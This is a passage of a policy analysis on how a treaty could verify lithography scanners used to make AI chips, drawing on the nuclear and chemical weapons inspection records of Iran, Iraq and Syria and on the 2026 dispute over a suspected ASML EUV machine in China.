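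The Board has also treated a failure to verify separately from a breach of duty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, describes two findings the Board made on 12 June 2025. The Board found Iran non-compliant for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and sites. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board did not accuse Iran of diversion in either finding.

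A scanner treaty's council could likewise find non-compliance without knowing where the scanner is. It would need to show, for example, that the state had reported the loss late, filed a false scrapping record or refused to open a warehouse.

Under the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States or China could probably block a finding that one of its own losses was unresolved and significant. The head of the inspectorate should therefore be able to make that finding without a vote and send the evidence to every party. Other governments could then refuse export licences on their own authority, even if the council did nothing.

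### What the gaps in Iraq and Syria turned out to be

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors compared what Iraq had made or bought with what it had used and what they could confirm was destroyed. But Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in the summer of 1991 and kept few records.

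Inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The chemical weapons were much harder to count. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, warned the Security Council against concluding that the missing agent existed, though he did not rule it out. Governments that favoured an invasion treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons.

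After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds. Over the following years, American troops came across about 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs, but these were remnants from before 1991 rather than a working arsenal.

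Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production plants, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014. But the declaration had gaps and inconsistencies. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the 152nd monthly report on the case, says that 26 problems have been raised since 2014 and only seven have been resolved.

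Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor gave inspectors access to sites. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. Britain called this further proof of deliberate deception, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September.

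The find does not explain all 19 open problems. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. Its teams had visited just over 20 of those by May. Items can also go missing under a cooperative government. In January 2026, inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

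The gaps in Iraq's and Syria's accounts were similar, so the size of a gap was a poor guide to whether anyone was hiding weapons. Evidence from outside the accounts was more useful. Chemical attacks in March 2017, more than three years after Syria's declaration, strongly suggested that the declaration was false. In Iraq, inspectors who returned in November 2002 searched for more than three months and found no stockpiles. That did not prove there were none, but it should have counted against the theory that hidden weapons explained the gaps. For a scanner, the outside evidence might be an order for parts that fit no declared machine, or AI chips that no declared plant made.

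### When inspectors cannot look

In Iran, the IAEA has been unable to take a physical inventory. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States followed on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent enrichment, the total contains about 265 kg of the isotope U-235, or 10.6 significant quantities (SQs).

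The agency has not been able to verify that stockpile since. In its June 2026 report, it could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location. It also could not say how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran has, because since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. The stockpile was still unverified when the agency reported again in November, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant the day before the attacks, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began.

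None of this shows that any uranium is missing. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the highly enriched stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but the agency can't report this as verified.

A scanner registry should make the same distinction. If inspectors reach the bay and find it empty, the scanner is missing. If a war, an earthquake or a locked gate keeps them out, the registry should list it as unverified until someone can look. But a state shouldn't be able to keep a scanner unverified indefinitely by refusing access. If it is still keeping inspectors out when an EUV or immersion tool's conversion time ends, and nobody has verified the tool, the registry should count it as missing.

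The IAEA Board waited 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant before reporting it to the Security Council in September 2026. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement by the four countries that proposed the resolution, published by the UK government, describes the delay as patience, meant to give Iran further opportunities to cooperate. The Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto action in the Security Council, so the association thinks action there is unlikely. A scanner treaty should therefore include some measures that take effect without a second political vote.

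### Who has to prove what

The Iranian case also shows how two sides can disagree about the burden of proof. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, likewise wants Iran to allay concerns about possible diversion. Iran replies that the attacks caused the problem, and has told the agency that normal inspections are "materially impracticable". Its foreign ministry denies any non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

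Iran has a point about the bombed sites, where a full inventory may be dangerous or impossible. But the IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information in Tehran, which would not have required entering a damaged building. In the period covered by the June report, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, although the 2025 attacks had left ten other declared facilities untouched. New attacks in February 2026 may partly explain why inspectors did not visit those ten. But by September the four governments were citing the agency's view that no technical or safety reason prevented access to the damaged sites.

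A state with a missing scanner cannot prove that the machine is nowhere in the country. The Office of Technology Assessment said of nuclear safeguards in 1995 that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never prove compliance. If a treaty required a state to prove that it had no hidden scanner, every honest state that lost one would fail.

It would be fairer to split the burden. The state would have to produce whatever it controls, including custody records, gate logs, witnesses and access to every place the machine might have gone. The inspectorate would have to prove anything it alleged beyond the machine's absence. If the state produced all of this, the case would be found "unresolved". If it held something back, it would risk a finding of non-compliance for doing so.

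A competent cheat could also do everything on the list, using forged logs and rehearsed witnesses, so cooperation should soften the consequences but the loss should still count toward the state's total. Honest states sometimes have terrible archives. The inspectorate can make allowances for records that predate the treaty, but after that owners know what they must keep. A government can also look guilty, and even want to, when it has nothing to hide. Iraq largely caused its own trouble by destroying its weapons in secret, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

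### Lowering the state's permitted chip output

Compensating measures are meant to limit the damage a missing machine could do while its fate is unknown. Scher and colleagues include export controls on chipmaking inputs, sanctions and visa bans among the means of enforcement in their draft, but they do not link any of these to a missing scanner.

If the treaty caps each country's output of AI chips, the inspectorate could assume that the missing tool is running and subtract its output from the country's cap. This would remove much of the benefit of diversion, since the country would have to give up one declared chip for every hidden one. It would also reassure rivals who worry about the total number of chips a country has.

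Cutting the number of declared chips would not remove the hidden ones. Inspectors can monitor declared chips, so having fewer of them does little to offset 390 secret chips that could complete a banned training run in a month. An innocent country would lose production because of a machine that may be scrap. The size of the cut would also be hard to justify, because estimates of a hidden tool's output range from 540 to 73,000 H100-equivalents a month.

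### Withholding parts, service and new tools

An EUV tool needs ASML's parts and engineers, so withholding them could stop a hidden machine from running. A complete cut-off would also stop the state's declared machines, including those that make chips for phones and cars. Customers in other countries would suffer, and the state might see little reason to stay in the treaty.

Under a narrower rule, suppliers would provide parts only in exchange for old ones. ASML would replace a worn laser module or mirror only after the plant returned the original, with its serial number. A plant could then no longer order spares for a declared scanner and send them to a hidden one. It could still strip parts from a declared scanner, but inspectors would notice. Suppliers could also refuse to sell a replacement for the missing machine. Otherwise, a state that had hidden a scanner would regain its full declared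 capacity and keep the hidden scanner as well.

These rules depend on the supplier. They would work best for EUV tools, less well for immersion tools once China makes its own in large numbers, and hardly at all for i-line tools.

### Inspecting the other machines more often

More frequent inspections are the mildest response and the easiest to defend, because they don't depend on any judgment about guilt. They could reveal a second loss early, or show that staff were stripping a declared machine for parts to supply a hidden one. They also take fairly little time. In a country with 19 remaining EUV tools, moving from monthly to weekly video counts would add 760 checks a year, or about 127 hours of work at ten minutes each.

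If the missing scanner is in a secret plant, extra inspections of the other scanners won't reveal it. Inspectors should put some of that extra effort into checking where a hidden scanner would leave traces, such as in purchases of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for wafers), in shipments of memory, and at firms that package chips.

### Writing the machine off

An inspectorate can't investigate every loss forever. Writing a machine off after a fixed period would free staff for newer cases and let an innocent government stop answering questions about a sale that nobody remembers.

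A time limit would also reward a cheat for waiting. In Syria, a ten-year limit starting with the 2013 declaration would have expired in 2023, before the change of government that gave inspectors access to the hidden munitions. A hidden scanner could easily outlast such a limit. A write-off should therefore end the active search but never delete the entry.

The write-off period could depend on the class of tool. A country with a quarter of the 3,000 i-line tools in the earlier example would add 0.75 losses a year if a tenth of clerical gaps remained unexplained. At that rate, it would take about 27 years to reach the assumed threshold of 20 through honest error alone. If losses were written off after 15 years, its honest total would level off at about 11, and a cheating country could hide eight machines in each 15-year period without reaching 20. That is probably tolerable for i-line tools,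 but not for EUV or immersion tools under the draft's strict limit, where even one hidden machine matters.

For those classes, the inspectorate should move an old unresolved loss to a permanent list and count new losses from zero. If it left the EUV tool in the running total, the total could never fall below one, and inspectors could no longer rely on it to detect new losses. They could still consult the permanent list when judging whether several missing machines would make a complete set.

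The right to reopen a case should require new evidence, or a rival could revive old cases whenever relations worsened. A part with a serial number found at a dealer's, a former employee's account or records from a newly opened archive would qualify. The inspectorate would also have to keep its original photographs and records for comparison. Reopening a case can involve a lot of work. In Syria, the OPCW (2026) has begun a complete inventory of chemical weapons sites, equipment and munitions.

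A scanner treaty should allow compensating measures to end even if the machine is never recovered, since an innocent government may never be able to find it. The OPCW faced a similar problem with Syria. In July 2020, its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the 2017 attacks, and to resolve every open problem with its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended several of its rights. As of late May 2026, Syria had still not completed any of the required steps, although its new government was cooperating. The OPCW restored its voting rights that July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Members had changed the rules the previous November to make this possible.

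### An EUV tool unresolved after a year

Suppose a country has 20 EUV tools and one disappears. The country reports the loss on time, answers every question and opens every site that inspectors ask to see. A special inspection finds nothing, and a year after the machine last sent data to ASML, nobody knows where it is.

The possible harm depends on when it could have started working. Allow the 120-day conversion time and assume another 90 days to finish the first wafers:

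- time available for finished chips: 365 − 120 − 90 = 155 days, or about 5.2 months
- output if it runs as well as a declared tool: 5.2 × 73,000 = about 380,000 H100-equivalents
- output if a hidden crew runs it badly: 5.2 × 540 = about 2,800

Either amount exceeds 390, though the true figure could be zero if whoever has the scanner lacks the rest of a chip plant.

The chance of diversion changes too. In the earlier example, 0.03 clerical gaps and 0.02 diversions a year remained after consultation. Suppose another year of searching explains 80 percent of those clerical gaps but uncovers only half of the diversions. That leaves 0.006 clerical gaps and 0.01 diversions, so the chance of diversion rises from 40 percent to about 63 percent (0.01 / 0.016). The rates are invented, but they show that a long and thorough search could still leave more than a one-in-three chance that the state is innocent.

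If the country's cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, also an invented figure, the cut depends almost entirely on which assumption the inspectorate adopts:

| Assumption | Monthly cut | Output still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| The missing tool runs as well as a declared one | 73,000 | 27,000 |
| The same output, multiplied by the 63 percent chance of diversion | 46,000 | 54,000 |
| A hidden crew runs it badly | 540 | 99,460 |

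The largest cut to the cap would severely penalize a state that had cooperated, and the smallest would hardly matter. A cut weighted by the probability that the machine is running would be wrong whether it is running or not. The head of the inspectorate should therefore leave the cap alone, declare the loss unresolved and significant, and apply the measures that would hinder a hidden scanner most and burden an honest owner least. These are counting the other 19 tools every week, supplying parts only in exchange for old ones, and allowing no replacement for the missing machine.

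If the state had refused to open the dealer's warehouse, the council could find it non-compliant and also cut its output. The cut would then be a penalty for the refusal, at a rate fixed in the treaty, and the state could end it by opening the warehouse.

The inspectorate would review the measures each year. After five years without new evidence, it might return to monthly counts and allow the replacement, but it would keep the exchange rule because the rule places little burden on a plant that complies with the treaty. If the scanner's mirrors and wafer stage then turned up in a scrapyard, with matching numbers, the inspectorate would change the finding to "explained". If one of those mirrors turned up in an undeclared plant instead, it would reopen the case and send the evidence to the council.

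## Would a registry have settled the 2026 claim about an EUV machine in China?

The cases so far began when a machine was found missing from its bay. In 2026, however, the United States suspected that an EUV machine was in China, although no chip plant had reported one missing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised the suspicion with ASML's executives in a series of meetings, and Bloomberg reported it on 19 June. ASML could answer with a worldwide count of its EUV machines, which is about as close to a registry as anyone has come.

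### The accusation and the denial

US officials gave no public evidence that an EUV machine was operating in China and did not say they had proof of one, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Several officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of bad faith and said it had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised gear for transporting the machines. They would not show documents because they considered the information too sensitive. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had aired similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

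ASML denied the claim, stating that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). After a meeting with Lutnick in April, the company had also circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, 314 EUV machines are in use and 26 are decommissioned, none of them in China, and customers cannot move a machine without ASML's help.

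Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some observers found the accusation ridiculous because an EUV machine is so hard to move and install. Those difficulties are good reasons to doubt that anyone secretly moved a complete machine. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a machine arrived in pieces over several years, and they give no reason to doubt that engineers built one in China.

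The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, has said little. On 10 July, the minister for foreign trade told parliament that the authorities step in when they have grounds to, and that they had none at the time (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma, 2026). The minister would not say publicly whether Washington had shared any evidence. An internal briefing from a week earlier, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the Bloomberg article as passing on "rumours" of EUV technology in China. Neither government seems to have published any evidence since.

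### From a company's list to a verified account

ASML's document is a book inventory of 340 machines. It may well be right, but ASML compiled it, and the officials who distrusted the company had little reason to take its word. An inspectorate would have to verify the list and check whether anything was missing from it.

A machine in crates or halfway through installation is neither in use nor decommissioned. At Rapidus, transport and installation took 108 days. If that is typical, and ASML sells 44 EUV machines a year as it did in 2024, about 13 machines (44 × 108 / 365) are between the factory and their first exposure at any time. A photograph with Liu's article shows a partly assembled one at Imec, a Belgian research laboratory, in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC bought an EUV machine that is still in the Netherlands, and it is hard to tell which category that one belongs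 in. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, so it presumably has old development machines as well. The inspectorate would need categories for all of these, and the total across categories would have to match the number of machines ASML had ever built.

Checking the 314 working machines would be fairly quick. Even one missing EUV tool is significant, so inspectors would have to see every machine instead of a sample. At ten minutes per live video check, this would take about 52 hours of work, or one working day for seven people. Inspectors would still have to visit some of the plants.

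None of this would require entering mainland China. If a registry had been counting EUV tools every month, the inspectorate could have answered Lutnick in April with a count no more than a month old. Instead, at least seven weeks passed between his meeting and the press reports, and the two sides were no closer to agreeing.

ASML's connection records would help inspectors decide which plants to visit. If dismantling a machine takes two weeks, inspectors could ask for a list of every longer interruption in each machine's connection since it was installed. A long repair and a theft would look the same in these records, so each long gap would need a service report to explain it.

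The 26 decommissioned machines, 8 percent of the list, are harder to account for because they may no longer send any data. For each one, ASML would have to show inspectors either the machine with its main parts in place or proof of what had happened to those parts. The company reuses most returned parts, so those from one retired machine may now be in a dozen working ones. Such reuse would be harmless, but inspectors could confirm it only by checking part numbers.

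### Diverted, rebuilt or home-built

Even if inspectors had done all this and found every machine ASML had ever built, with the right serial numbers, Lutnick could still have been right that an EUV machine was operating in China.

| Explanation | What a complete count of ASML's machines would find | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone diverted a registered machine | One machine missing | An empty bay, a long break in the machine's data, freight records |
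| Someone rebuilt a machine from ASML parts | Nothing missing, unless the parts came from a listed machine | Missing mirrors or spares, ASML part numbers inside the machine |
| Chinese engineers built their own | Nothing missing | A design unlike ASML's, with parts that no Western supplier made |

A complete count could therefore rule out only a diverted machine. That would be valuable, since diversion was the accusation with the most serious consequences for ASML, but the count would provide almost no evidence about the other two.

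Reuters reported in December 2025 that a project in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine partly from used ASML components. Two people with knowledge of the project said that it sometimes buys parts through companies that hide the real buyer. If their account is right, some EUV components had reached China by 2025. The prototype casts some doubt on Tom's Hardware's view that it is impossible to assemble an EUV machine from spare or scrap parts.

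That would not contradict ASML's denial. The company said only that it had not shipped such parts itself, and a supplier, a dealer or a customer disposing of its spares could have done so. The denial also covers only equipment specially designed for use in an EUV machine. A frame for transporting one might not fit that description, particularly if it can also carry DUV modules. The American officials may have seen records of real shipments that ASML did not regard as EUV equipment. With an agreed list of controlled items, an inspectorate could at least have established whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about a definition.

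Such a list should include an EUV machine's mirrors, though it could not include all 100,000 of its parts. The mirrors take months to make, and the German company Carl Zeiss supplies them to ASML. Reuters reported that the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to get optics of that quality. Zeiss could tell the inspectorate how many sets it had made, and inspectors could trace each set to a listed machine, a store of spares or a scrapyard. If they found every set, a machine rebuilt in China would have to use mirrors made there, and it probably could not yet print the fine layers of an AI chip.

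The same prototype is the main reason to think the machine may have been home-built. Former ASML engineers working under false names built the prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor. An informant who recognised ASML parts and former ASML staff there might have reported an ASML machine in good faith. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Washington may have had different information. But the prototype never had an ASML serial number, so no count of ASML's machines could have found it, and it would be in a registry only if China had declared it.

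### How far China has got

The prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a light source for EUV machines and said that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. The light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

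The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. That possible motive is a reason to discount the announcements, but it does not apply to the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret.

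A treaty would also have to worry about machines that no commercial chipmaker would want. ASML's production machines use light sources of a few hundred watts. If a 15-watt source gave a twentieth of the 160 wafers an hour assumed earlier for an EUV tool, it would expose eight. Suppose that it ran half the time, with 20 exposures per wafer and three good chips from each:

8 × 720 hours × 0.5 / 20 × 3 = 432 chips a month

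That is slightly more than the 390 H100-equivalents that could complete a banned training run in a month. The calculation is generous because it assumes chips as good as an H100 and a machine whose optics and wafer stage match ASML's. Even so, it is a good reason to register a home-built EUV tool at its first exposure rather than at its first sale.

Immersion tools need the same rule because China now makes its own. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher quoted in a report carried by Euronext, argues that American export controls created the business case for Chinese lithography. If she is right, other new makers may follow.

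### What each government could have done

Under a treaty, the United States could have taken its suspicion to an inspectorate in confidence, with details that others could check. With a serial number, inspectors could have checked within a day whether that machine was in its bay. With the date and description of a shipment of transport equipment, Dutch customs could have looked for the export declaration. ASML would have its own copy of that paperwork, so disclosing those details might have revealed less about American sources than sharing a photograph from inside a Chinese plant. In the North Korean case, Washington gave the IAEA satellite images of two particular buildings, which were more specific than anything officials made public in 2026.

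The Netherlands would then have had to answer questions about ASML's exports. If the treaty had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government would have had ten days to answer and to explain how its answer resolved the matter. The minister took 17 days to reply to parliament, and the reply would not have been a sufficient explanation because it did not mention what the authorities had checked. The government had some reason to withhold details, since it does not discuss individual companies in public. But it could have sent the inspectorate a confidential file with the export licence and delivery record for each EUV machine, and the location of the one SMIC bought.

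The minister also agreed with the questioner that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls. Consultation fits that principle, because it would require the government to answer an accusation without requiring it to act on the accusation.

The Netherlands could not have accounted for machines that had already left the country. The governments now hosting them would have had to arrange the counts, and many of the machines are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A treaty that included China would need to settle who represents those plants. This would be awkward but possible, since the IAEA has long inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan under a separate arrangement.

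A visit to a site in China would have been the most informative step and the hardest to obtain. A challenge inspection needs a particular site, and the Shenzhen laboratory is the obvious candidate. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could have vetoed the visit. It could also have argued that the rules did not cover the laboratory, because the draft defines chipmaking equipment by its use for AI chips and the prototype has never made a chip.

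If China had agreed, inspectors could have checked the machine's origin in a few hours without seeing how it worked. An ASML machine is about the size of a bus and the prototype is many times larger, so even its outline under covers would have shown that it wasn't just a stolen scanner. Staff could then have uncovered the serial numbers on the mirrors, the laser and the wafer stage so that inspectors could compare them with the suppliers' lists. Several matches would have suggested a machine rebuilt from ASML parts, while no matches would have suggested a home-built one, unless someone had filed the numbers off.

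The visit could have helped China by clearing the laboratory of holding a stolen machine. But Reuters was told that the prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, and inspectors who read the part numbers might have exposed the dealers who supplied them, so China would probably have refused. The inspectorate could then have reported that it had found every ASML machine but could not rule out a Chinese-built one. ASML would no longer have had to prove a negative, and the dispute over Shenzhen would have been between the US and Chinese governments.
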